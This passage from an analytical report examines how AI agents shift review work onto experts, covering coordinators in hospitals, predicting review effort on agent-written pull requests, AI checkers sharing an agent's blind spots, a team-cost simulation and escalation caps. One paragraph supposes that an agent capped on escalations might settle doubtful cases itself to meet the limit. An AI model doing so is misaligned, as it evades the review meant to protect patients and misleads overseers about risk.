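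The American studies of shared notes and orders suggest that this middle tier must be large enough to finish cases, not just prepare them. Coordinators also need permission to act, because if they can only add a comment before a doctor decides, the doctor still has to open every case. Coordinators who see only exceptions may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like, as specialised supervisors might, so it would help to leave them some routine work. An employer that is unsure how many coordinators it needs should probably cut jobs slowly, since Danish hospitals had so much trouble rehiring secretaries.

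### Sorting before an expert looks

Experts would also save time if software could predict which cases will take a lot of work. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried this on 33,707 pull requests by coding agents. Projects accepted 28.3% of them in under a minute. Almost all of these came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in general. Acceptance this fast also suggests that nobody reviewed the change after submission, and it doesn't establish that the code was good.

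The researchers then trained a model to predict which fifth of pull requests would take the most review effort, measured by the number of reviews and comments. The model used only information available at submission, such as the number of changed lines, the types of file and whether the description contained a plan. When maintainers looked at the 20% of pull requests that the model ranked highest, they caught 69% of the high-effort ones. Out of 1,000 pull requests with 200 high-effort ones, they would catch 138 and miss 62. Picking 200 at random would catch about 40.

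Most of the model's success on later pull requests came from using their size, since large changes attract more discussion. It was less accurate on projects it had not seen in training. It also missed small changes that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's feedback.

More importantly, the model predicts effort, not danger. The Danish referral with the dangerous clotting value was a short form marked "planned", and a model trained on effort might well have classed it as easy. A hospital would need a model trained on harm, which would require good records of past mistakes.

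Sorting also leaves open who handles the laborious cases. Dao and colleagues recommend that projects quickly reject any complex change an agent submits without a plan. A software project can do that, but a hospital can't turn away a patient because the referral is complicated. If the agent returns the referral to the doctor who wrote it, the work moves to another expert.

### Software as the first reviewer

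A second AI system can check the agent's work before a person sees it. This saves experts time only if they can then review less, and both systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, the second system catches 80, and a doctor catches 60% of the rest, so eight get through. But the 20 errors the second system missed are probably the more convincing ones, especially if both systems run on the same AI model. If the doctor catches only 30% of those, 14 get through. A different model that reads the original documents instead of the agent's summary should share fewer of the agent's blind spots. Planting known errors in the agent's work would show how many blind spots remain.

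*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much checking is worth paying for. The simulated team has human developers and eight kinds of agent, which do work such as writing features, fixing bugs, reviewing code and looking for security flaws. Developers have to supervise most kinds of agent, so their time limits how many of those the team can run. A search program looks for the cheapest team that can keep up with the work, counting salaries, the agents' running costs and the cost of bugs that reach customers. Herbold repeated this for 432 scenarios, varying the skill of the developers and agents, the agents' price, the pace of the project, the cost of bugs and how quickly neglected code slows the team down.

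Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than teams of people alone, but weaker agents offered no consistent advantage. The agents' ability mattered more than their price, because better agents need less supervision and make fewer errors. At realistic speeds, the best teams still spent more on developers than on agents.

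Developers' work also changed. In the scenarios with the most capable and cheapest agents, they spent a median of 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs, while agents wrote the new features. This resembles the pattern in customer service and screening, where people keep the harder cases. But the result comes from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real teams. The model also assumes that the reviewing agents need no human supervision, so it may understate their cost. It has only one kind of human worker, so it can't show whether lower-paid staff should take some of the load.

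### Limiting what reaches the expert

An organisation can also limit escalations to the number its experts have time for. If a doctor sets aside an hour a day for exceptions and each takes six minutes, the doctor can handle ten at most, and fewer if cases mustn't wait long. The limit protects the doctor from the queues and tiredness that weaken checking, but any case over the limit has to wait, go to somebody else or go ahead without review.

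Limiting the agent's intake is safer than limiting only its escalations. If the agent escalates one case in five, a doctor who can handle ten exceptions a day can support an intake of 50 cases a day. Coordinators would handle any further cases from the start. This reduces the saving, but it prevents the agent from creating more exceptions than the doctor can handle. A limit on escalations alone could lead the agent to settle more doubtful cases by itself, because that is the easiest way to meet the limit.

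### Work that disappears

The best outcome would be for agents to remove the work altogether. The strongest example here is note-taking. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system gave its AI scribe to 556 clinicians, and the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million. Clinicians in the trial spent less time on notes, so the scribes' work doesn't seem to have simply moved to them. But only 12 of the 66 had used a scribe before, and the trial excluded anyone unwilling to give one up. In the emergency department pilot, doctors did more of the writing when AI replaced a human scribe.

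Alibaba's agent also finished about a third of its customer service chats without a person taking over, though customers gave those chats lower ratings. But writing notes and answering standard questions are only part of an intermediary's job, and there is much less evidence on coordination in the narrower sense, such as rebooking patients and chasing results. The neurology practice in Florida cleared its backlog of messages with an AI phone system, but staff still had to book the appointments.

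The clearest case of coordination work disappearing, the Copenhagen neurology department's shorter error lists, didn't involve an AI agent.
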